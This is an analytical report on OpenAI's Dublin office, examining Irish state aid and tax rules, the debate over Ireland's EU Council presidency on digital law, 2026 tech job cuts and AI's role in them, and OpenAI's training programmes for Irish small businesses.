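The regulation also requires aid to have an "incentive effect". A company must apply in writing before work on the project starts, and state the project's costs and how much public money it needs. For large companies, the regulation also requires proof that the aid changes what the company does, but only if the aid is "ad hoc", meaning outside an established scheme. EU Monitor's summary omits that limit. IDA Ireland's grants probably come under schemes, in which case applying on time would normally be enough, and a grant can be legal without proof that it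 made a difference.

These rules expire on 31 December 2026, before OpenAI fills most of the jobs. The Commission's draft replacement would allow more generous aid for training in digital skills, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils overhaul of state aid rules to streamline competition safeguards*. The draft would also no longer require evaluations of aid schemes with large budgets, which would make it harder to find out whether they work. In late October The Guild, an association of research universities, was still lobbying for changes to the draft.

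If OpenAI receives a grant, the public should eventually be able to see it, because governments have to publish awards of more than €100,000 under the regulation, normally within six months. If IDA Ireland approved a grant at the time of the October announcement, it might not appear in the EU's public register until April 2027.

### Tax now and tax later

Ireland taxes trading profits at 12.5 per cent. Under an international agreement, groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million a year have had to pay at least 15 per cent since 2024. OpenAI's revenue is far above that threshold.

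Kwon told Reuters in 2023 that tax had played no part in the choice of Dublin, since a low rate is worth little to a company without profits. But a group can lose billions while its Irish company makes a small profit. American parents often pay a foreign subsidiary its costs plus a margin, and the subsidiary owes tax on the margin. If OpenAI employed 570 people in Dublin at an average cost of €200,000 and paid the Irish company a 5 per cent margin, the costs would be €114 million, the profit €5.7 million and the tax, at 15 per cent, about €855,000 a year. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI does not seem to have explained how it divides income between its companies.

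The tax credit for research and development could matter sooner. The government has decided to raise it from 30 to 35 per cent of eligible spending, according to IDA Ireland, so a company that spent €1 million on qualifying research would get €350,000. IDA Ireland's *Innovation* page says the credit covers running costs as well as capital spending. Ireland pays it in cash, in instalments, to companies that owe no tax, so OpenAI would not need a profit to benefit. But the work has to seek an advance in science or technology and try to resolve a technical uncertainty. Connecting an existing model to an insurer's files would often fail that test. OpenAI could therefore gain financially if the Dublin lab does qualifying research.

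The tax rate would become important if OpenAI made large profits and recorded them in Ireland. On each €1 billion of profit, it would pay €150 million there and €250 million at France's standard rate. Microsoft records large profits in Ireland with a modest staff. *The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union Should Welcome Scrutiny from Academia* (Dempsey and Marchese, 2026) cites figures from the company's first country-by-country report. Microsoft made $47 billion of pre-tax profit in Ireland, or roughly $7 million per Irish employee, against a worldwide average of $375,000.

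### Would OpenAI have hired in Dublin anyway?

Economists use the term "additionality" for the part of an investment that would not have happened without state support. If a company planned 450 jobs and would have created 400 of them anyway, only 50 are due to the support. But nobody can observe what the company would have done without the support, and the company has a good reason to exaggerate how much it needed the help.

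The state's cost per job also depends on additionality. If IDA Ireland gave €3 million towards 450 jobs and all of them depended on the grant, each would cost about €6,700. If only a tenth of them did, the grant would have produced 45 jobs at about €67,000 each.

The best evidence on grants suggests that a low figure is more realistic, at least for large companies. *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) reviewed 30 studies of incentives offered by American states and cities, and concluded that typical incentives changed the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the firms that received them.

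*Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and colleagues, 2019) studied British investment subsidies under the EU's regional aid rules. Changes in those rules made some areas eligible for larger subsidies for reasons unrelated to how their firms were doing, so the researchers could separate the effect of the subsidies from other causes. Where subsidies became more generous, manufacturing employment rose at small firms, but large companies took the money without expanding.

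*The Effect of R&D Subsidies on Private R&D* (Görg and Strobl, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in Ireland with and without research grants. At Irish-owned plants, small grants increased private research spending. At foreign-owned plants, grants of any size neither increased nor reduced it. None of these studies covers an office of engineers and sales staff, but two of the three found no effect on companies that, like OpenAI, are large or foreign-owned.

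Tax rates have a clearer effect. De Mooij and Ederveen (2003), in *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that a tax rate one percentage point lower typically went with 3.3 per cent more foreign investment. Much of that investment is companies moving money and ownership between countries, which does not necessarily create jobs. Ireland's tax rate is also available to every company, whether or not IDA Ireland supports it.

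OpenAI had strong reasons to be in Dublin even without a grant. Its European customers need sales and support staff in the EU, and since February 2024 its Irish company has given it a single lead regulator for data protection. Dublin also has thousands of people who have done similar jobs at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kwon gave similar reasons in 2023, and Sam Altman mentioned a skilled workforce and access to global markets in IDA Ireland's announcement that year. Companies tend to praise their hosts in announcements, but OpenAI's later behaviour fits these reasons, since it kept hiring in Dublin and took a building with room for more people than it had then promised to employ.

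IDA Ireland's support could more easily have affected the size of OpenAI's Dublin office than whether it opened at all. Lawyers and privacy engineers need to be near the Irish regulator, or at least benefit from being nearby. Forward deployed engineers travel a lot, and OpenAI could have based them in Paris or Munich. If the support changed anything, it probably led OpenAI to base some of those engineers in Dublin, or to do so sooner. Most of the 450 jobs would probably have gone to Dublin without it.

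### The call for Ireland to step aside

Ireland's attractiveness to technology companies became the subject of a European dispute in the summer of 2026. On 1 July Ireland took over the presidency of the Council of the EU for six months, which involves chairing most negotiations between member states. On 9 July more than 50 academics, including Shoshana Zuboff and Mariana Mazzucato, asked it to give up chairing those on digital law and corporate tax. By early August close to 100 had signed the request, according to Dempsey and Marchese.

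The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published the letter as *Open letter calling for Ireland to recuse itself from digital matters during EU Council presidency*. It names OpenAI among seven companies with their EU headquarters in Ireland. The signatories argue that Ireland depends on such companies and has favoured them as a regulator and as a tax authority. They object that Ireland has never concluded an EU-wide inquiry into Google, and they cite the €13 billion in back taxes, plus interest, that the Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland in 2016, a decision the EU's courts upheld in 2024. They propose that Lithuania, next in line for the presidency, chair these negotiations instead.

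The letter overstates two points, though neither error affects its main argument. It describes "the current Data Protection Commissioner" as Meta's former chief lobbyist in Ireland, but Niamh Sweeney, who held a senior post at Meta, is one of several commissioners. It also refers to ten years of the GDPR, which has applied only since 2018.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, has also called for Ireland to recuse itself. Johnny Ryan, who has led the group's work on technology companies, signed the letter, so the two calls are not entirely independent.

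The tax figures are the best support for the claim of dependence. The Brussels Times reported figures from the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, showing that two companies paid almost 40 per cent of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, or roughly €11 billion. The watchdog did not name them, but Stan (2026), in *Ireland takes EU presidency with Big Tech conflict*, wrote that they were understood to be Apple and Microsoft. If the two companies halved the profit they record in Ireland, the state could lose more than €5 billion a year.

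Ireland depends on foreign companies for jobs too, though less on any single one. More than 100,000 people work in the technology sector. According to the Irish Examiner, American companies employ 218,567 people in Ireland, or 70 per cent of the total at IDA Ireland's client companies.

### The leaked draft on AI training

Critics gained a specific example in September, when the privacy group noyb obtained the Irish presidency's draft changes to the GDPR. The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the draft, companies could train and run AI on personal data without asking for consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interest". Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called the plan a "digital expropriation", and the group said it could cover data that companies collected years ago and data about people who have never used an AI service.

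Member states removed the clause on AI from the main text in June, and Ireland's draft restored it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told The Brussels Times that the Irish version went further than the Commission's original proposal. He also said Google and Meta had had dozens of meetings and other contacts with Irish policymakers about the package.

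Such a clause would benefit OpenAI by making it much harder for a regulator to conclude, as Italy's did in its annulled decision, that the company had trained its models without an adequate legal basis. The clause would probably change less in practice than "expropriation" suggests, because AI companies already rely on legitimate interest for training. But they currently have to defend that choice to regulators, and the clause would settle much of the argument in their favour.

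The draft is better evidence of a problem than the companies' presence in Dublin because it concerns what Ireland did as chair, but it does not prove that Ireland acted for the companies. The Brussels Times reported that Germany and other large member states informally support the idea, and a chair who wants an agreement has to write a text they will accept. An impartial chair might have produced something similar. It would be more damaging if Ireland had restored the clause before those states asked for it, but no evidence of that seems to have appeared.

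### Ireland's replies

Martin insisted that Ireland would be an "honest broker". Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said the same and pointed out that this was Ireland's eighth presidency. A good record is relevant, but Ireland had much less corporate tax at stake in most of the earlier ones. Shortly after the letter appeared, photographs emerged of Burke dining with Meta executives at the US ambassador's residence in Dublin, reportedly to discuss the presidency's digital agenda. Ministers routinely meet companies affected by new laws, but the dinner made Burke's assurance harder to accept.

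Scott (2026) gives a better defence in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda is Really Set*. He compares the presidency to chairing a board meeting. Ireland helps set the agenda and runs the negotiations, but it inherited most of the proposals from the Commission, which had already turned from writing digital rules to simplifying them. Ireland also cannot pass a law by itself. Most digital laws need a large majority of member states and the European Parliament's agreement.

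This limits the damage a biased chair can do, but the chair still decides which compromises to put in writing and when to discuss them, and the other governments then negotiate over its text. The September draft is an example of this power.

Scott also points to France, which chaired sensitive negotiations on farm policy in 2022 although it is the EU's largest agricultural producer and receives the most farm subsidies. Nobody demanded that France step aside. The comparison shows that the academics were asking Ireland to meet a standard the EU does not normally apply, but not that the usual standard is good enough. The cases also differ because the EU had adopted its main reform of farm subsidies in December 2021, a month before France took the chair, whereas the changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation during Ireland's term.

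Barry Colfer, research director at the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin, told The Brussels Times that Ireland's views on digital rules are not unusual in the EU. He thought some of the criticism came from countries that envied Ireland's success in attracting investment. Envy may explain criticism from some governments, but it does not explain criticism from academics who have no investment to gain.

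Recusal would have made the least difference on tax, because EU tax laws need every member state's consent. Ireland could veto a tax on digital companies whoever was in the chair. It is under considerable pressure to do so. The Irish Times' *'Severe risk' proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin* (2026) reported on 5 December that the business association Ibec had written to Martin expressing "deep concern" about a Commission idea for such a tax.

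The academics have a stronger case on data protection. Ireland has one vote among 27 and about 1 per cent of the EU's population, so writing the drafts gives it much more influence than it would otherwise have. Ireland would have given up little by letting Lithuania chair that one negotiation, and doing so would have removed a reasonable suspicion. The final law might not have been very different, given the support from larger countries.

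### How much OpenAI adds

OpenAI adds very little to Ireland's dependence at present. If it kept both job promises and employed 570 people in Dublin, it would account for about 0.2 per cent of jobs at IDA Ireland's client companies. The tax of €855,000 in the earlier illustration would be less than 0.01 per cent of what the two largest taxpayers paid in 2024. If OpenAI left Dublin, the harm to its staff would be greater than the effect on the state's budget.

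The tax OpenAI pays in Ireland could grow much faster than the number of people it employs there. If it recorded as much profit per Irish employee as Microsoft does, 570 employees would mean about $4 billion of profit and $600 million of tax a year. Ministers would then have a strong reason to protect the company's interests, even though it would still be a small employer. OpenAI is nowhere near that, because it still makes large losses.

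OpenAI's meetings with Martin in Dublin and San Francisco already give it more access to the government than most employers of 120 people could expect. The government's hope of attracting investment from AI companies may influence policy well before OpenAI's taxes do.

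## Whether the new jobs make up for those being lost

OpenAI's new jobs replace only a small part of those Ireland's technology sector is losing. By October 2026, Meta, TikTok, Oracle, PayPal, Workday and the contractor Covalen had announced about 2,200 job cuts in the country that year. OpenAI has promised 450 jobs and may need until 2028 or later to fill them.

Economists distinguish gross job creation, which counts every new job, from net job creation, which subtracts the jobs that disappear. TikTok's restructuring in Dublin cut 670 roles and created about 320 others, according to The Irish Times' *Who's hiring and who's firing in Ireland's technology sector?* (2026). That is a net loss of about 350 jobs. In August, The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) had put the net loss at about 300.

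Gross and net job figures also differ nationally. Irish employers created 147,313 jobs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Central Statistics Office (CSO) data in The Irish Times' *Labour market churn rises in third quarter* (2026). Yet The Irish Times' *State's labour force reaches 'record high' of 3m people* (2026) reported that the number of people in work rose by only 58,700 over the year to that quarter. OpenAI's 450 jobs are a gross figure, less than a third of the number Irish employers created on an average day that quarter.

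### The cuts of 2026

| Company | Posts | Month | Reason given or reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 150 | April | AI expected to do the work; savings to pay for AI infrastructure |
| Covalen | More than 700 | April | Meta, its client, plans to use more AI for content moderation |
| Meta | Up to 350 | May | Efficiency, and offsetting other investments |
| TikTok | 670, before 320 new posts | July | Efficiency; work moves to other offices, outside firms or AI |
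| PayPal | About 160 | August | Lower costs and simpler operations |
| TikTok | About 12 | September | Efficiency |
| Workday | Up to 80 | September | A worldwide reduction, in Ireland mostly of people managers |
| Oracle | Up to 70 | October | As in April |

Most of these figures come from the October article in The Irish Times. *Tech sector job losses* (Taylor, 2026) reported Oracle's April cuts, and *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) and *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (The Irish Times, 2026) give the dates of TikTok's two rounds. The posts add up to about 2,190, or 1,870 after subtracting TikTok's new ones. Several of the figures are maximums, so the final number may be lower.

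Job losses are hardest to count at Covalen, an Irish outsourcing company whose staff moderate content and train AI for Meta. Taylor wrote in *Meta workers are bracing for another round of job cuts* (2026) that Covalen was laying off more than half of its 720 workers, but 720 seems to be the number of redundancies, not the size of the workforce. Mullally added the 720 to Meta's 350 in *Tech workers are so well paid, many don't bother to join* (2026) and argued that Meta's real Irish losses were around 1,070. Covalen had also cut more than 300 jobs earlier in the year, which are not in the table.

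The 2025 job cuts in Ireland are harder to count because companies mostly announced worldwide totals. The Irish Examiner's *Employment in the tech sector falls by over 20,000* lists 9,000 cuts at Microsoft in July 2025, 11,000 at Accenture, and 30,000 at Amazon between October 2025 and January 2026. All three employ people in Ireland, but the newspaper gives no separate figures for cuts there.

### How many of the cuts AI caused

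Taylor pointed out that people can lose their jobs either because AI can do their work or because their employer wants to save money for data centres and chips. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google expected to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

Meta's cuts are mainly meant to save money. A spokesperson said they would "allow us to offset the other investments we're making", according to People Matters' *Meta begins fresh Ireland layoffs as Zuckerberg pushes AI overhaul*. Meta planned to spend $135 billion on AI in 2026, about as much as in the previous three years combined, according to a BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Up to 350 jobs under threat at Meta in Ireland*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also said that one or two people can now do in a week what once took dozens of people months, so AI may also be taking over some of the work.

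At Covalen, AI is replacing people more directly. Meta announced in March that it would rely more on AI for moderation and need fewer contractors, and Covalen put its staff on notice a month later. Oracle gave both kinds of reason. TikTok said the work would go to three places, one of them AI, but did not say how much AI would do. PayPal is under pressure from competitors, and Workday is removing managers while it keeps recruiting AI engineers.

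AI accounts for about a third of the job cuts if only Covalen's are attributed to it, and nearly three quarters if all of TikTok's main round and all of Oracle's cuts are added. The true share is probably in the lower half of that range, since companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role. Christopher Paye, who runs the recruitment company StepStone in Ireland, told The Irish Times that AI was "an easy way to reduce headcount" while presenting the cuts as forward-thinking.

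Some cuts would have happened anyway. Employment in Irish technology rose from 130,000 before the pandemic to almost 190,000 at its peak, and companies have been reversing part of that expansion. Meta's virtual-reality project, the metaverse, was also an expensive failure.

### Is the sector shrinking?

The CSO's household survey found 169,200 people working in information and communications technology (ICT) in the first quarter of 2026. That was 20,300 fewer than a year earlier, a fall of 10.7 per cent. Computer programming and consultancy accounted for 16,200 of the 20,300. OpenAI's 450 posts would offset about 2 per cent of the total fall.

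Payroll records, by contrast, show that the number of jobs in technology and related sectors barely changed between September 2022 and the end of 2025, going from about 121,000 to 120,700, according to The Irish Times. The survey figure rose from 159,500 to 170,500 over the same period. IDA Ireland's figure of "more than 100,000" technology workers, which The Brussels Times quoted, is consistent with either measure.

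Bank of Ireland's *Economics Weekly June 26th 2026* (2026) attributed the weak first quarter mainly to sampling error and said the slowdown in technology was unlikely to reflect AI yet. Income tax receipts had risen by 7.5 per cent in the first five months of the year, which would be odd if employment had stalled. The bank's chief economist, Conall Mac Coille, had already said in The Irish Times' *Numbers working on-site in Ireland return to pre-pandemic levels for first time* (2026) that an earlier fall of 7 per cent "doesn't tally" with other data. A survey by another bank, AIB, found that technology employment grew in May at its fastest rate for a year, according to The Irish Times' *Employment in tech sector rose at steepest rate for a year* (2026).

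Bank of Ireland's doubts about the national total were well founded. The survey showed flat employment in the year to March, but annual growth was back to 2.1 per cent by the third quarter. Technology therefore probably did lose jobs, but far fewer than 20,300. Payroll records are the better guide to the change because they don't depend on a sample. However, they miss self-employed contractors, and these figures end before the cuts of 2026.

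### Young workers

In a study published in February 2026, Ireland's Department of Finance grouped sectors by their risk from AI and compared their employment growth between 2023 and 2025. Employment grew by about 4 per cent in the high-risk sectors, which include technology and finance, and by about 6.25 per cent in the low-risk ones, according to CNA's *AI adoption already hitting Irish graduate jobs, finance department says*. In technology, employment fell by 20 per cent among people aged 15 to 29 and rose by 12 per cent among those aged 30 to 59.

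The gap had widened by May, when the department's economist Hrynczuk (2026), in *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland*, compared average employment in the year to March 2026 with the average two years earlier:

| Risk from AI | Growth, all ages | Growth, ages 15 to 29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1.5% | −4.3% |
| Medium | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Low | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Whole economy | 4.5% | 2.4% |

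Young people did slightly better than everyone else in the medium- and low-risk sectors, so a general slump in youth employment cannot explain what happened in the high-risk ones. Over-hiring during the pandemic might explain it, because a company with too many staff usually stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, which hurts graduates most, with or without AI. Hrynczuk accepted that over-hiring may have contributed in technology but believed the trend extended to many other high-risk sectors, according to The Irish Times' *Young people chasing jobs in tech and professional services hit hardest* (2026). The update also includes data for the first quarter of 2026, which Bank of Ireland distrusted.

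Later evidence is mixed. In August, the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, which advises the government, wrote that AI was likely to be behind some of the slowdown in youth employment but that it was "too early to be definitive", according to The Journal's *AI is 'likely' behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland*. Two days after OpenAI's October announcement, The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026) reported another bad sign for graduates. But attendees at a December conference were told that older and younger workers had suffered about equally, according to The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026). Youth unemployment also fell by 1.5 percentage points in the year to the third quarter, though that figure covers every sector, including those where AI has little effect.

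On balance, it has become harder for young people to start a career in Irish technology, and AI is probably one of several causes. School leavers seem to have noticed, as the number choosing an ICT degree as their first preference fell from 4,067 in 2023 to 3,265 in 2026, even though total applications rose.

### The figure of 7 per cent

The best-known Irish figure on AI and jobs was assumed rather than measured. The Irish Times' *Job losses and AI* (2026) reported a warning that as many as 200,000 workers, about 7 per cent of everyone in work, could soon lose their jobs. The warning was based on a study by the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), an independent research body, and the Department of Finance.

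Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *AI & income inequality in Ireland*, took the 7 per cent from a 2023 American study and labelled it an "upper bound". They used it in a model of Irish households based on 2022 survey data. They moved workers into unemployment at random, with more of them from the occupations most exposed to AI, and raised the wages of those who kept their jobs. In the simulation, average household income after tax and welfare fell, and inequality rose slightly or moderately.

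The study helps show who would bear the loss, but not how large the loss will be. As ESRI's *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality* acknowledges, the study also could not include any new jobs that AI might create, so it can't show whether those jobs would make up for the old ones.

The Central Bank's figures are measures of exposure, not forecasts. Its economists Yadav and McIndoe-Calder (2026) found that at least 14 per cent of workers may be in jobs that are highly exposed to digital technology but unlikely to become more productive because of it. The Irish Times' *Policy action required to mitigate AI disruption in labour market* (2026) cites a higher figure from their article, 31 per cent of workers at potential risk of substitution, chiefly in clerical and customer service jobs. The higher figure presumably uses a looser definition.

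### Who could move to OpenAI

Few of the people losing jobs could become forward deployed engineers, but some could work for OpenAI in other roles:

| Jobs being lost | Closest work at OpenAI in Dublin | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content moderation, data annotation | User operations | Many more applicants than posts |
| Business support, people management | HR, finance, user operations | OpenAI needs few such staff |
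| Junior programming | Engineering | Too little experience |
| Experienced software engineering | Forward deployed or privacy engineering | Work with customers, or specialist privacy knowledge |

Experienced engineers are the best placed to get the new jobs. Meta and Oracle both included engineering teams in their cuts, and OpenAI asked for at least five years' experience when it advertised for forward deployed engineers in London. Junior programmers don't meet that requirement, however good they are. Their prospects are getting worse because AI is taking over simple coding while the companies that make it want more experienced people.

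Content moderators might find work in user operations, since they already apply rules to difficult cases and deal with distressing material. Four of the 14 vacancies OpenAI listed in Dublin before the October announcement were in customer support. But Covalen alone is cutting more than 700 jobs, and OpenAI would not fill all its support jobs with people from Covalen.

The jobs differ widely in pay. Mullally reported that many Covalen workers earned €32,000 a year, whereas a job-board advertisement listed pay of €220,000 to €280,000 for forward deployed engineers in Dublin, roughly seven to nine times as much. The Communications Workers' Union said 460 of those losing their jobs at Covalen would get no redundancy pay because they had worked there for less than two years. Without that money, they will find it hard to take time out to retrain.

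Nicholas Bennett, one of Covalen's data annotators, has already changed occupation once because of AI. He translated Japanese and French for almost three decades until there was little work left, and joined Covalen in 2024. At 61 he is out of a job again, though he has found a few months' work editing machine-translated books, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026). Central Bank research suggests his difficulty is common. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder found in *Digital Transformation* that people whose digital skills match other jobs poorly are less likely to change occupation.

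OpenAI's hiring can still help people who don't get jobs there. If it recruits an engineer from Stripe, the payments company, Stripe may fill the vacancy with someone from Oracle. But the vacancies created this way will mostly be in similar jobs, so they are unlikely to help a moderator in Sandyford.

### Other companies hiring for AI

Anthropic plans to add 200 jobs in Dublin by 2027, in engineering, sales and finance. With OpenAI's 450, that makes 650 from the two leading AI companies in the city. Version 1, a cloud company, is recruiting 250 people, largely because of a new AI studio in Dublin. In late 2025 Workday announced 200 jobs over three years at an AI centre there. It later put up to 80 other jobs at risk.

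These four companies have promised 1,100 jobs. Stripe and the database company MongoDB have each announced another 200, though neither is mainly an AI company and MongoDB is opening its new office in Cork. The total of 1,500 is about 700 short of the roughly 2,200 jobs being cut, a much smaller gap than if OpenAI's 200 jobs are counted alone. Both lists are incomplete, and the new jobs will arrive over several years, while most of the cuts take effect within months.

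Dublin may also be getting the less ambitious part of the industry. Mike Beary, who used to run Amazon Web Services in Ireland, told the Los Angeles Times that the country was "losing out to London for the most transformational AI roles". OpenAI's decision to put its research in London and its applied lab in Dublin supports his view.

### The jobs that 200 jobs support

Well-paid employees spend money in restaurants, crèches and shops, and their employers buy services from local firms. The local multiplier is the number of further local jobs that each new job supports. In *Local Multipliers* (2010), Enrico Moretti estimated that each skilled job in an American city supported about 2.5 jobs in local services if it was in an industry that sold beyond the city. Neil Lee and Stephen Clarke (2019) found a much smaller effect in Britain, where ten new high-technology jobs supported around seven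 local service jobs, many of them poorly paid.

For OpenAI's 200 jobs, the British estimate gives 140 further jobs (200 × 0.7) and the American one gives 500 (200 × 2.5). The lower figure is more sensible for Dublin because Britain's economy is closer to Ireland's and some of OpenAI's jobs are in customer support.

Even 140 may be too many. Unemployment was 4.7 per cent in November, according to RTTNews' *Ireland Jobless Rate Remains Stable At 4.7%* (2026). Kate English, Deloitte Ireland's chief economist, described a rate of 5 per cent as "near full employment" (Burke-Kennedy, *Irish unemployment remains near historic low of 4.8%*, 2026). When so few people are out of work, a café that needs another waiter will often hire one from another café. The extra spending then raises wages and prices more than employment.

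Dublin's housing shortage makes this worse. Any engineers OpenAI brings from abroad will need homes there, and they can outbid waiters and other service workers. Higher rents leave other residents with less to spend and discourage service workers from moving to the city. Building more homes could relieve the shortage, but English said construction was also short of skilled workers.

The multiplier also applies to job losses. At the British rate, losing 350 jobs at Meta would eliminate 245 others, more than OpenAI's 200 posts would add.

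### Can AI companies be Ireland's next big employers?

Optimists can point out that large employers start small. TikTok employed about 3,000 people in Ireland at its peak, and OpenAI has grown from three employees there to more than 120 in three years. Despite heavy layoffs, payroll employment in technology was almost the same at the end of 2025 as in September 2022, so other employers must have created about as many jobs as the sector lost. Ireland is also adding jobs that need AI skills two to three times as fast as neighbouring countries, according to the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs. Nobody in 2026 can list all the occupations that cheap AI will make possible, and Hrynczuk cited research finding that 60 per cent of today's American jobs did not exist in the 1940s.

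Ireland has 2.88 million people in work, so AI would need to displace only one job in 6,400 to cancel out all 450 of OpenAI's posts. If the losses fell only among the 31 per cent of workers whom the Central Bank considers at risk of substitution, one in 2,000 would be enough. AI companies also sell their products partly on the promise that customers can do more with fewer people. The Next Web's *OpenAI is adding 250 jobs in Dublin as Ireland loses tech roles* was therefore cautious, if anything, in suggesting that those jobs may not offset the thousands already lost.

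The pessimists are probably right that the new jobs won't make up for those being lost, but this is a poor argument against the Dublin office. Irish companies can buy ChatGPT wherever OpenAI puts its staff, so Ireland would have saved very few jobs by turning OpenAI away, and would have lost the new ones. The lab is a partial exception, because its engineers may help Irish customers automate work sooner. OpenAI's products also probably had little to do with the largest job cuts of 2026, since Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, develop their own AI models.

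So far AI has not reduced the total number of jobs in Ireland, which is at a record. Whether that lasts depends on facts that nobody has yet established:

- **Recovery of junior hiring.** If pandemic over-hiring was the main cause of the fall, technology companies should recruit graduates again once they have finished cutting, even as they use more AI. Payroll records by age for 2027 would be a fair test.
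- **Differences between similar firms.** The Department of Finance compared whole sectors. It would be more convincing to compare Irish firms that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, and see which hired fewer people.
- **What happened to those laid off.** Tax records could show how many of the people who lost jobs at Covalen, Meta and TikTok were working a year later, and for how much.
- **Where the AI companies' recruits came from.** A post that OpenAI fills with someone from Google adds to Irish employment only if Google, or another employer further down the chain, hires someone who would otherwise be out of work or abroad.

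## What the programmes for small firms and founders offer

The training programmes in OpenAI's October announcement are meant for Irish businesses too small to be worth a forward deployed engineer's time. Friar promised to roll out an "SME Academy" for small and medium-sized enterprises more widely and to expand OpenAI's partnership with Dogpatch Labs, a start-up centre in Dublin. OpenAI's only known in-person training for small firms in Ireland so far was a one-day event in March 2026, which more than 120 businesses attended.

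The programmes are part of OpenAI for Ireland, which OpenAI launched on 14 November 2025 with the Irish government, Dogpatch Labs and Patch, a non-profit for people aged 16 to 21 who want to build their own products. OpenAI and the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment promised an "SME Booster" for 2026, with workshops and mentoring for small firms nationwide. Dogpatch Labs would hold practical sessions for founders and connect them with OpenAI's experts. Patch entered a three-year partnership that would let it expand its summer programme and offer fellowships, grants and mentoring. By the time OpenAI announced its Dublin office in 2023, it had begun giving Patch mentoring and access to its technology.

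In October 2026 OpenAI added the Founder Cafe, also with Dogpatch Labs. About 150 "high-potential founders" will learn to use ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, according to TechCentral.ie.

| Programme | Who may join | What it teaches | Length | Who pays | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SME Booster | Small firms nationally | Practical AI skills | Not stated | Not stated | None reported |
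| SME AI Accelerator, Dublin | Small firms, by application | ChatGPT | One day | OpenAI and Booking.com | More than 120 firms |
| SME AI Accelerator, online | Small firms | ChatGPT | One hour | OpenAI and Booking.com, apparently | Not stated |
| SME Academy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Founder Cafe | Selected founders | ChatGPT, Codex, API | Not stated | Not stated | About 150 planned |
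| Patch | People aged 16 to 21 | Coding and building AI products | Three-year partnership | OpenAI contributes | Not stated |

### Booster, Accelerator and Academy

OpenAI seems never to have explained how the SME Academy relates to the SME Booster. The Academy was not part of the 2025 launch, and IPUT's July 2026 statement mentions OpenAI for Ireland but neither the Academy nor the Booster. The phrase "wider roll-out" implies that the Academy was already running by October, but only the March event is known to have run, and it had a third name, the SME AI Accelerator.

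The Accelerator could plausibly be the Booster. It offered the practical training and mentoring that OpenAI had promised, in the promised year, and Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, gave a welcome speech. But it was the Dublin stop of a European tour rather than a national programme. OpenAI's *SME AI Accelerator* lists events in Dublin, Warsaw, London, Munich, Milan and Paris, and its acknowledgement of partners includes Booking.com and Retail Excellence Ireland but not Smyth's department. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment launched its own scheme, AI – Good for Business, in May, and did not mention a Booster in the announcement.

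The word "academy" may come from the United States. In July 2026 OpenAI started an American programme for small businesses that includes in-person "AI academies", according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT program for small businesses*. The SME Academy probably continues the March training under OpenAI's newer name and has replaced the Booster. If so, OpenAI had held one day of the promised national training in person by October, plus whatever training firms followed online.

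### What the firms learned in March

The Dublin day ran from nine until shortly after three. The firms practised on a sample business, a florist called Harbour Bloom, using materials from OpenAI's *Dublin SME AI Accelerator* (2026). They first turned a weekend offer on spring bouquets into an Instagram caption, an email and a sign for the shop. Then they uploaded the florist's sales figures and customer reviews, asked ChatGPT what stood out, and had it draft replies to the complaints.

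After that the group built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own saved instructions and documents. One option was an assistant that answers customers' questions from the shop's written policies and asks for missing facts instead of guessing. The firms spent the last 100 minutes of practical work building something for themselves. OpenAI told them to test it on three normal requests, an unusual request and a request with missing information, and to include a step where a person checks the result. This is a small-scale version of the testing that forward deployed engineers do for large customers, and it is probably the most valuable thing taught that day.

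Ten minutes of the event were on privacy. That looks short, given that 32 per cent of the Irish SME leaders in a survey OpenAI commissioned for the event named data privacy and security as an obstacle.

The online version offers much less. OpenAI describes it as a one-hour introduction in which a café owner, for example, might build a planner that drafts posts about the daily specials. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* sets a target of 20,000 firms in six countries. Six events the size of Dublin's would train about 720 firms, or less than 4 per cent of that number, so most participants will have to take part online if OpenAI is to reach its target.

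Google has promised more places in Ireland alone. It and Bank of Ireland are offering up to 10,000 of the bank's small-business customers a free online course that takes less than ten hours, according to Adworld's *Google Partners With Bank of Ireland to Offer 10,000 AI Scholarships to* (2026). The bank promotes the course through a website called the SME AI Academy, which is unrelated to OpenAI's SME Academy.

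### How many small firms use AI

Estimates of the share of Irish businesses using AI range from a sixth to nine tenths, depending on the survey, and the official figure is the lowest. According to the CSO, 17.2 per cent of small enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 28.6 per cent of medium-sized and 57.7 per cent of large ones. The CSO's *Information Society Statistics* defines small enterprises as those with 10 to 49 people, so the figure leaves out businesses with fewer than 10. Across all sizes, use rose from 8.1 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025, and it has presumably risen again since.

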